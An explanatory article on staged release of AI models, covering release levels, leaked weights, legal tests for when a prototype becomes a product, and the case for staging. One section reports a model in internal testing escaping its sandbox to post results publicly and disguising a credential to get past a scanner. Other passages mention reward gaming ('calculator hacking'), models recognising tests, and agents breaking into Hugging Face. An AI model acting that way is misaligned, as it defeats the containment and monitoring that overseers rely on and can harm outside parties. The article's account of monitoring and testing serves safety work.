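# When to release an AI model: staged release, and how time, safety standards and outside conditions set the pace

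## What a staged release is

In a staged release, a developer makes a new artificial intelligence (AI) model available in steps. The developer opens the model to a few people, or opens only part of it, watches what happens, and widens access later. The alternative is to release the whole model to everyone on the same day.

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and often images after training on enormous numbers of examples. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. Much of the difference between forms of release is in who holds that file.

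### Release and deployment

Release means making a model usable, in any form, by people outside the organisation that built it. Deployment is a broader term for putting a model to use, including use by the developer's own staff, which is called internal deployment. A model can do a great deal of work before it is released. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before their public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The internal-public gap is the difference in ability between the models a developer uses itself and those the public can use.

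Writers define internal deployment differently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) uses "internal deployment" only for systems that nobody outside the organisation can use, and "external deployment" for what others call release. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object that this is too narrow, because a model that customers can buy may also be writing training code inside the company. They therefore include any model that does privileged work there, such as AI research or maintaining the company's core systems. Their definition is better for assessing risk, since internal use continues after the public has access. The narrower definition is more useful for discussing the timing of a release, because it marks when outsiders first have access.

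### Ways to widen access

The most obvious way to stage a release is to admit more users over time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Google may begin with tests by its own staff, go on to trusted outside testers, and then open a model to a small part of its user base, such as subscribers to its Gemini Ultra plan. A limited preview is a stage in which only chosen outsiders have access. If those outsiders defend computer systems, the preview may give them a head start, a period in which they have an ability that attackers lack. General availability begins when any customer may use the model on standard terms.

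A developer can also add functions in stages. In a chat window, a person types each request. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, which makes large-scale use much easier. Fine-tuning lets the customer change how the model behaves by training it further on examples they choose. Tools let the model act, for instance by searching the web or running code. Each addition allows uses and misuses that the previous stage did not.

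Developers add safeguards to a hosted model to block or detect harmful use, such as refusals, input and output filters, and account monitoring. They may also cap the number of requests. A developer can loosen any of these restrictions for everyone, or only for customers whose purpose it has checked.

The remaining two ways concern the model itself. A developer can release a small, weak version before larger ones, and it can publish the weights. Moonshot, a Chinese company, let customers use its model Kimi K3 on its servers from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

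Even when a model's weights are published, not everyone can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which is the practical ability to use it. They estimated that the chips needed to run the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model with weights published by Meta, cost at least $200,000, excluding servers. A closed model offered through a simple web page may well reach more people, including more malicious people with no technical skill.

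### The gradient from closed to open

The standard classification of these options comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. The paper examines systems from 2018 to 2022 and arranges the ways of releasing them in six levels.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
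| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step | OpenAI's language model GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or chat window that takes requests | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3, as first released |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
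| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

With each step down the table, outsiders can inspect and study more, and the developer has less control. Solaiman sees danger at both ends, because closed systems concentrate power in a few rich companies and open ones make harmful use hard to prevent or even notice. Separately from the level of access, the developer has to choose whether to vet users. It can limit both hosted models and downloads to people it has approved.

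The "gradual or staged" row differs from the table's other five levels because it describes movement between positions rather than a single position. Solaiman partly concedes this in remarking that GPT-2, which began as a staged release, might now count as downloadable. It is more useful to think of staging as a path through the table. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 took a short path, moving from a hosted page to an API after seven months.

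### What a developer can take back

The most important difference between the steps on that path is whether the developer can reverse them. It can as long as the weights stay on its own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with open weights, meaning weights that anyone can download. People were downloading it more than three million times a month. If OpenAI stopped offering it, those copies would still run.

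Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains why the two cases differ. A model is both a file that people can read and copy and a tool that does things. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane calls this structured access, and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy without them. When users have the weights on their own machines, modification and reproduction controls are very hard to maintain, and without them the use controls fail too.

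Shevlane's example suggests that a developer can't allow only the good uses of a model by limiting the information it shares. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model until they found substitute code online, after which they could use it without restriction.

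Even a hosted release is only partly reversible. Closing an account ends the user's access but doesn't undo what they have already done with the model. According to Commey, a capable adversary can also distil a hosted model, that is, train another model on its answers, and keep the result.

A leak can make a model's weights public before the developer intends, as happened with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model from Stability AI. In 2022 the company planned to offer the model on its own servers first and publish the weights later. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* described a first stage with more than 10,000 testers making 1.7 million images a day, weights for researchers who obtained access, and a public release "soon". Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. They appeared on the message board 4chan, where users made pornographic fakes of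 celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August. The official release came on 22 August, as Willison (2022) noted in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*.

Stability AI's chief executive called the leak "unfortunate" (Mind Matters, *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say*, 2022). The public release was so close that the leak probably changed little about who ended up with the model, but the company lost the option of stopping the release if the test turned up something bad.

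Meta had similar trouble with its language model LLaMA. It meant the model for researchers and governments, but LLaMA also reached 4chan, most likely through someone with early access, as Al-Sibai reports in *Loose Lips*. Solaiman concludes that restricting who can download a model is an unreliable technical barrier, though it still hinders sharing somewhat. A release therefore becomes irreversible before publication, when the first copy of the weights leaves the developer's control, even if the recipient is a carefully chosen researcher.

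Deleting a model quickly does not help either. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model named WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that several people had already uploaded copies elsewhere by then.

Engineers have looked for compromises between hosting a model and releasing it in full. Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, in which the user's machine runs some layers of the model and the developer's server runs the rest, so the user never holds a complete copy. This is slow because the two machines must constantly exchange data, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part when both the model and the hidden share are small. Nobody yet knows how much harder reconstruction is at the scale of the strongest models. Developers could also make a model run only on particular secure chips,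 which Casper and colleagues expect to help only in niche applications.

### How the meaning shifted

Software makers already used the phrase "staged release" for a practice unrelated to dangerous abilities. Android Developers Blog (2018) recommended that app makers send a new version to a fraction of users, widen the fraction as their confidence grew, and halt the release if a bug appeared.

OpenAI gave "staged release" its AI meaning in 2019, when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the idea as using findings from the smaller models to help decide about the larger ones. Because OpenAI could not recall weights it had published, it could be cautious only with the models it had not yet released.

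Once developers hosted their models, they could offer the strongest one without handing it over. In the post *Staged release*, Stein-Perlman writes that the term "has no precise definition" for models available only through an API. Roughly, it means releasing narrowly at first and using that period to notice and fix problems. The developer could release a weaker version before the full model, limit access to a small number of users, or leave out some functions, such as fine-tuning and plugins (add-ons that connect the model to other software). Of these, only releasing a weaker version first was part of staged release in 2019. Solaiman's 2023 definition, by contrast, still includes a timetable, with stages spread over a "predetermined amount of time".

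If any narrow start counts as a staged release, a company can describe almost any launch as staged. A stricter definition would require an interval between steps and something the developer could learn in that interval that would change the next step. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights eleven days after it began hosting the model, which might or might not meet that definition, depending on what Moonshot was looking for.

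Developers who publish model weights seem to stage their releases rarely, or at least rarely report doing so. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of staging, though they warn that some developers may have done it without reporting it. According to Commey, the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1, OpenAI's gpt-oss and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, all came out on the day the models were announced.

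### Things that resemble a staged release

A plain delay moves the whole launch to a later date. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model for more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). The model came out on 5 August, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025). Extra time for testing can be well worth having, but a delay alone doesn't give the developer evidence from outside use, which is the main thing a stage provides.

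A gradual rollout can look identical to a staged release from the outside, but the two differ in why a company would pause. The software developer Zach Holman, whom Willison (2024) quotes, recommended splitting a launch into pieces partly to ease into the "server load" of new code. A company that would pause only for overloaded machines is managing its servers, even if it admits one per cent of users at a time. A company can also do both at once, and then outsiders can hardly tell which consideration set the pace.

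A restriction on access is a stage only if the developer intends to lift it should things go well. Shevlane describes Google's cloud service for analysing images, which recognises the faces of only a fixed set of celebrities, and Google limits which customers may use this feature. These restrictions are permanent, so this is structured access without staging. Structured access and staging often go together, because a developer that controls access can widen it bit by bit.

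### What triggers the next step

A release condition is a statement, fixed in advance, of what must be true before the next stage of a release begins. It can be based on time, safety standards or outside circumstances.

Some release rules depend on elapsed time, as Solaiman's predetermined period does. Others depend on meeting a standard. Altman's postponement worked this way, because OpenAI wanted to finish its tests and did not know how long they would take. Still others depend on circumstances outside the developer's control. In late June 2026, for example, OpenAI said that the US government had asked it to stagger the release of its newest model so that safety evaluations could come first, as the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported.

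## Where a research prototype ends and a deployed product begins

Any rule about when to release a model needs a date to count from. People often dispute that date, because a developer can call its model a prototype while the public already uses it as a product.

Many of a developer's duties begin when a model goes from prototype to product. In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House a safety report for every major public release of a model more powerful than the state of the art (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). California law requires a report when a developer "deploys" a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to run a set of tests "before deployment" and to publish details of its risk assessments when a model "launches". A company that can decide whether its model counts as released, deployed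 or launched can also decide when these duties start.

In most of these disputes, outsiders were already using the model, so it had been released in the broad sense. People disagree about whether the developer was trying out a prototype or launching a product. They use four tests to decide: the developer's own label, the legal definition, the number of people exposed, and how much users rely on the model.

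### The developer's label

Under the label test, a release is a prototype for as long as the developer calls it one. The usual labels come from the software industry. A "beta" is a nearly finished version that outsiders try before the official one. A "preview" gives early access, often with no promise about how reliable the version will be or how long it will last. Developers promise even less for an "experimental" version, and they call a version a "research preview" when they mainly want to learn from what users do. These stages end when the product becomes generally available. No standard defines the labels, so each company uses them as it likes.

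The labels can still affect what a company publishes about a model. Google moves its Gemini models from "experimental" to "preview" to general availability, and publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, according to Gülen (2025) in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*.

A label is clear from the first day and tells users what support to expect. But the company that has the duties also chooses the label, and keeping it takes no effort or money. Google labeled its email service Gmail "beta" from 2004 until 2009, by which time many millions of people depended on the service.

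The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups, publishes *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which gives developers three questions for checking whether a release counts as research. Does it mainly demonstrate research, for example as a demo? Would a business have to do significant extra work before using the model for real work? Is the model more limited and less robust than commercial equivalents? These are good questions, but a yes to any one of them can be enough, so a demo with a hundred million users could qualify as a research release.

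### The legal definition in Europe

Legally, a model becomes a product when it meets the statutory definition, whatever its maker calls it. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed definitions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but left the wording relevant here unchanged. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the consolidated text.

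The Act covers both general-purpose AI models and AI systems, such as a chatbot built around a model. "Placing on the market" means "the first making available" of either one on the EU market. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. "Putting into service" applies only to systems and means supplying one for first use, either directly to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". The Act uses "deployer" to mean roughly a professional user, not someone who launches a system.

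Under European Commission (2025) guidelines, a company places a model on the market when, for example, it offers the model through an API, a cloud service, a download page, a mobile app or a chatbot on a website. None of these examples depends on the model's label, price or number of users. Only the first availability in the EU counts, so if a company opens a model to Americans in March and to Europeans in May, its release date under the Act is in May.

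One of the Act's two research exemptions covers models and systems that a developer builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Matteo Pistillo reads this narrowly, because of the word "sole" and because the Act's preamble separates scientific research from product-oriented research. To tell the two apart, he borrows from the EU's regulation on chemicals, under which scientific research happens in controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can include trial runs in a full-scale factory. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw in order to study the flaw is scientific research, but training a model to improve a laboratory's next commercial one is not. Pistillo also cites Hacker, Engel and Mauer, who argue that a public release can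 hardly have research as its only purpose.

The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. It does not cover a public beta, because the Act adds that "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." A developer can still run a real-world test without it counting as a launch, provided the test is temporary and follows the Act's conditions for such trials. The Act defines the subjects of these tests as people who take part, and defines informed consent for them. A beta that anyone can join, with no end date, does not resemble this kind of test.

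### The legal definition in California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, uses "deploy" to mean something close to release. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, a developer deploys a frontier model when it offers the model to a third party "for use", or lets that party modify it, copy it or build it into other software. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

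The definition leaves out three things:

- Use by the developer's own staff is not deployment, because no third party has the model.
- Giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" is not deployment either.
- The law calls a model "frontier" only if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it, so it ignores smaller models however many people use them.

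The exception for evaluation makes sense because a developer has to be able to show an unfinished model to outside testers before it writes the report describing their involvement. But the statute does not specify whose purpose counts. A company that opens a research preview may mainly want to evaluate its model, while its users mainly want help with their homework. If the company's purpose counted, nearly any preview could qualify for the exception. The more natural reading is that the exception covers people who receive the model in order to test it, which would exclude members of the public who sign up to a chatbot.

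### The number of people exposed

Under the exposure test, a model becomes a product once more than a certain number of people outside the developer can use it. The number of users matters because rare failures become common at scale. If a model does something seriously harmful once in a million conversations, that happens about once every three years at a thousand conversations a day, but about a hundred times a day at a hundred million.

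A threshold based on the number of users is hard to set and hard to apply. Nobody has a principled reason to prefer ten thousand users to a million. A developer learns how many people use a model only after launch, which is too late for a duty to test before release, and if the weights are open, the developer may never find out. Counting users also misses people who never use the model but receive messages or images that others make with it.

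Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 defines release by the number of users. The AI Act mentions a model's reach in its definition of systemic risk, and SB 53 uses computing power and revenue. Widely used products can also lack public documentation. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, includes an audit of the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public model card, the short document in which a developer describes a model's uses, tests and limits. The audit could not show whether these companies had safeguards they did not write about.

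A developer can fix part of the exposure test by capping the number of users. If it admits at most 5,000, it knows the maximum exposure in advance and can decide what it must do before raising the cap.

### How much users rely on the model

If reliance is the test, a model becomes a product when people act on its output without fully checking it, or would lose something if the developer withdrew it. Payment is one sign of reliance. Building the model into other software is a stronger sign, because that software's developers then have to do work if the model changes.

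The test of whether users rely on a model comes closest to the everyday meaning of a product. By this test, a warning that the model is experimental may not be enough to keep it a prototype, because a user can read the warning and still use the model to prepare quarterly accounts. But reliance grows gradually and differs from one user to the next, so it never gives a clear date when a prototype becomes a product. The developer can look for signs of reliance in usage logs, which outsiders mostly can't do.

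Reliance on a model is also a poor guide to its misuse, because an attacker can try ten models and use whichever one answers without depending on any of them.

The four tests give conflicting results for most of the disputed cases. For the two older cases, the legal column below shows the result under the EU's current rules, which were not in force at the time.

| Case | Label | Legal definition | People exposed | Reliance |
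|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Prototype | Product on the first day | Product within a week | Product within months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Prototype | Product on the first day | Product within days | Product within weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Prototype | Product once customers in the EU or California have it | Prototype | Product |
| A model used only by its developer's staff | None | Not deployed in California, disputed in the EU | Prototype | Product |

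### ChatGPT

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, saying it wanted feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. Five days later, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users. In February 2023, the company began selling a subscription for $20 a month.

OpenAI may well have meant the label "research preview" sincerely, and users did help the company find faults. But the label described what OpenAI wanted from the release and gave little indication of how it would affect people. In January 2023, New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks because of worries about pupils' learning. Teachers who had never used the program were already dealing with its effects, without having agreed to take part in a preview.

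The exposure test gives the right answer here, but too late to be useful. Nobody could have known on launch day that usage would pass a threshold of a million users in less than a week.

The launch of ChatGPT would be treated differently under European and Californian law. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include a free chatbot on a public website, so under the current AI Act OpenAI would have placed the underlying model on the market the day Europeans could use it. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* records that the Act's chapter on general-purpose models began to apply only on 2 August 2025. Had California's SB 53 existed at the time, OpenAI would almost certainly have owed no transparency report, because the model behind ChatGPT took far less computing power than the law's threshold.

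### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025. In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025), then chief technology officer of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, called Gemini 2.5 "our most intelligent AI model". He reported that the new version ranked first by a significant margin on LMArena, a site where users compare models' answers. Within days Google opened it to free users of its Gemini app without publishing a model card.

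Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was missing because the release was experimental, according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google put off a detailed technical report until the 2.5 series became generally available. An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome", as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

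Google's case depends on the word "experimental", which its own documents used inconsistently. The April card called the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". Google revised the card when it released a newer version in May, and its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* says in a footnote that the March model would now be called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". If the label decides which duties apply, a developer should not be able to change it afterwards.

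The label also fits poorly with the rest of the launch. Google had promised the White House that it would report on public releases more powerful than the state of the art, with no exception for experiments, and it advertised this release as state of the art. One of the Partnership on AI's questions is whether a model is weaker than commercial products, and Google boasted that this one beat them. Users also came to rely on the model quickly. Some developers who had built on the March preview protested in May when Google began answering their requests with the newer version. They accepted that previews carry risks, but they still wanted the old model back.

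*Google breaks its promises*, in the newsletter Transformer, called the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro one of the most irresponsible in recent memory, which seems too strong. Google had tested it before release, and later reported that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels, its thresholds for dangerous abilities. The harm was that outsiders had to take the results on trust for three weeks, and would have had to even if the results had been bad.

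Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI, too, published the system card for its Deep Research model, the equivalent of a model card, weeks after releasing the model. SB 53 now requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a frontier model, even if it calls the model experimental.

### A research preview with a price list

Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, as a "gated research preview". Its customers are a few dozen organisations that maintain important software and use the model to find weaknesses in that software. They reach it through Anthropic's API or three large cloud services. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists prices of $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produces, though Anthropic covers much of the cost with credits.

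This release is labelled research and has very few participants, but it looks like a product in law. The European Commission lists selling a model through an API as an example of placing it on the market, provided that someone in the EU can buy access. Under California law, the participants are third parties with access "for use", and they are mainly doing security work with the model, not evaluating it. That work also makes them rely on it considerably.

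The "Preview" label did little harm in this case, because Anthropic used it to signal narrow access and still published a system card with its test results. Google seems to have moved in the same direction since 2025. It first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to 217 pages, by the blogger thezvi's count in the review *Gemini 4 Argon*.

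### A model that never leaves the company

The hardest case is a model that only the developer's staff can use. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did. He also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the most advanced internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. Developers use such models in their own operations. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve, for example, has improved the efficiency of the company's data centres, its chip design and the training of the Gemini models on which it is built.

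When only a company's own staff use a model, no customer sees a label. The staff may still rely on the model more heavily than users do anywhere else, because the company is building its next product with it.

Whether the AI Act applies is an open question. Pistillo's argument that it can apply has three steps:

1. When a developer gives staff in a European office an internal coding agent, it supplies an AI system "for own use in the Union", so it puts the system into service.
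2. The Act has no category for putting a model into service, as opposed to a system. But its preamble provides that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
3. The duties for models would therefore begin in the office, perhaps months before the first customer arrives.

A developer without European staff might not escape, because the Act also reaches systems abroad whose output someone uses in the EU.

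One objection is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The preamble also exempts models used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. And Pistillo himself admits that it strains ordinary language to say a company has placed a model on the market by letting its own engineers use it. Even so, a model that writes much of the code in a commercial product is surely essential to providing that product. If courts follow the text, the exemption for internal processes will cover much less than developers might hope.

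California law does not count internal use of a model as deployment, but it requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of that use and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn about a model long before the public does.

OpenAI's framework covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. This wording closely follows SB 53's, which suggests that a company can adopt a statute's definition as its own.

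### A loose line or a strict one

The case for a loose line starts with research, which needs outside testers. They find problems that a company's own staff miss, and a developer can fix these more easily before customers have built anything on the model. If every early version needed a 200-page report, developers would show fewer of them to outsiders. They would probably keep using the unreleased versions themselves, so the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they release would widen, and fewer people would be checking the models. Users of an experimental model have also been warned of the risk, and many gladly accept it in return for early access.

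The warning argument applies only to people who read the warning. Someone who receives a fraudulent email written with a preview model never agreed to the risk. The warning also doesn't stop the sender, who may welcome a model with unfinished safeguards.

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute argued for a strict line when she spoke to Nolan and Kahn. She said nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and check its safety afterwards, yet AI companies do roughly that. The comparison is a little unfair for hosted models, since a company can correct one overnight and a carmaker can't fix its cars that quickly. It fits open-weight models much better. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology made an argument that is harder to answer. He said the companies had chosen these transparency promises themselves, and if they couldn't keep them, they were releasing models too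 quickly.

At least for the most capable models, the strict side has the better argument that a developer's duties should begin on the first day outsiders can use a model for their own purposes. That date is easy to identify and hard to move. If duties depended on the label, a developer could postpone them by calling the model a research prototype while more people used it, and it has a strong commercial reason to let use grow. SB 53 uses roughly the date of first outside use, and its size threshold exempts university groups and small companies.

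Those who favor a looser line between prototype and product are right that a developer's duties should not all begin at once. A developer could publish a short account of its dangerous-capability tests on the first day of access, and a fuller one before it raises a cap on users or adds an API. Google followed a similar order in 2025, publishing a model card first and a technical report later. Its mistake was publishing the card three weeks after the first users got access.

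A developer that wants to keep calling a release experimental could also define what that means. The AI Act's definition of real-world testing is a reasonable model, because it requires the test to be temporary and to gather data for a purpose. A developer following that model would announce before a preview how many people may join, what it wants to find out, and the date on which it will either close the preview or accept the duties that apply to a product.

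## The argument for releasing in stages

The case for staged release rests on five premises:

1. Tests before release miss some faults.
2. Use by a small group reveals some of the faults that the tests missed.
3. A fault does less harm while few people use the model.
4. The developer can act on what it learns, and will.
5. Other people can use the time between stages to prepare.

Together, the first four claims describe a developer that gives up some of a model's early benefits to get information. If any of the four is false, it gives up those benefits for nothing. The fifth can justify a staged release by itself, because a school or a software company may need the extra time even if the developer learns nothing from its first users.

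### What tests miss

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give three reasons why earlier tests are a poor guide to how a model will behave after release. The tests cover too few of the ways people will use the model. Testers choose prompts that tend to provoke failures, so the results are little help in estimating how often failures happen in ordinary use. And models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

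The team works at OpenAI and could compare the company's tests with real ChatGPT conversations. It looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more from one model to the next. In 54% of cases, OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts correctly predicted whether the misbehaviour would become more or less common, which is little better than chance.

A developer could build better tests instead of staging its releases, and Williams and colleagues have built one. They take past conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. On the same comparison, this simulation got the direction right 92% of the time. It would also have exposed "calculator hacking", a way GPT-5.1 gamed its training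 objective, before that model came out. If simulations become good enough, developers will learn little more from a narrow release.

Simulations are not accurate enough yet. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team traces most of its large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in the tools the model uses. Better engineering may fix these differences. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

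The other limitation, which is harder to fix, is that the replayed conversations come from an older model. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, users will ask for things that nobody had asked for before. Williams and colleagues found that this mattered less than the environment, but they compared neighbouring versions of GPT-5. Simulation can probably replace a narrow release for a small update, but it is least reliable for a big jump in ability, when a developer most needs the information.

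### What a small group can reveal

Software engineers already test new models on live traffic. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes three methods. In a shadow deployment, the new model answers real requests, but users don't see its answers. In a canary release, the company sends a small share of requests to the new model and compares its quality, speed and cost with the old one's. In an A/B test, the company gives two groups of users different versions and compares the results. Shadow deployment is the safest, but only the other two show how people react to the model.

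OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of limited use exposing faults that tests had missed. The company gave some employees monitored access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest rules asked for entries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly.

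In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them, and put them back together while its program ran.

OpenAI paused access, turned these incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session, because each step could look harmless by itself. When it replayed some of the situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. The deployment was internal, so no customers were involved, but a first stage of outside use would work the same way.

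A small group will often miss rare faults, however. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a first stage with 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of containing even one example, and it takes three million to bring the chance to 95%. Even then, someone has to notice the fault. Early users are also seldom typical, because the developer picked them or they were keen enough to volunteer. Slow harms are even harder to see. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gives the example of a new social media algorithm that looks harmless in the short term but changes people's behaviour once it is everywhere.

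A narrow stage is therefore good at finding faults that are common, quick to appear and easy to recognise. Finding common faults is still valuable because they do more total harm than rare ones of the same severity. A developer can also choose the first users to suit the danger, for example by giving a model with hacking abilities to security experts.

### How harm grows with use

The harm from occasional bad medical advice grows with use, so admitting only 1% of users prevents about 99% of it. Other dangers don't grow this way. One person who gets workable help with a biological weapon can do enormous damage, and a model that breaks out of its sandbox may cause harm even if it has no customers.

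In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the incident as the start of a wave of similar admissions. OpenAI responded by changing how it contains models during research, and it now cuts its training computers off from the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Capping the number of outside users would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI did not fully control even the GitHub incident. It closed the public post quickly, but other contestants had already seen the model's method and used it in their own record attempts.

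Releasing in stages can limit harm if the developer restricts what the harm depends on. For bad advice, that is the number of users. For help with building weapons, it is who the users are. For a model that may act on its own, it is the tools, credentials and network connections the model can reach. A first stage that admits a random one per cent of the public, with every function switched on, gives little protection against the worst cases.

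### Whether the developer acts

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but it may choose not to. By the end of a first stage, the company has probably announced the product, paid for the computers to run it and heard from happy customers, so it has a strong incentive to read an ambiguous result as a good one. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company had an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro.

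OpenAI has stopped before. It paused access to the long-running model, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In both cases no customer had the model yet, so stopping was easier than taking away something people were paying for. This favours staging in one respect, since a company can more easily withdraw a model from 500 testers than from half a billion users. But a developer that wants outsiders to believe it will act should publish its release condition before it knows whether the model meets it.

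### Time for others to prepare

Schools, banks and software companies can adapt to a new model only if they know what it can do, and a delay alone doesn't give them that information. If fifty companies have access and everyone else has only a press release, most people will carry on as before until the model reaches them, and the delay won't have helped them.

A developer can make the time between stages more useful by publishing what the first stage revealed and by including in that stage the people who will have to respond, such as those who maintain widely used software. The time matters less if the new model is barely better than one already on sale, because there is little to prepare for.

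### A worked example

The first four premises don't establish whether the information is worth what is given up to get it. To work that out in a simple case, suppose a model is useful for 10 periods and yields 10 units of benefit in each. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault, which will cause 200 units of harm if it reaches all users.

Releasing the model to everyone at once yields 100 units of benefit and carries a 10% chance of losing 200, an expected loss of 20, so the expected net benefit is 80.

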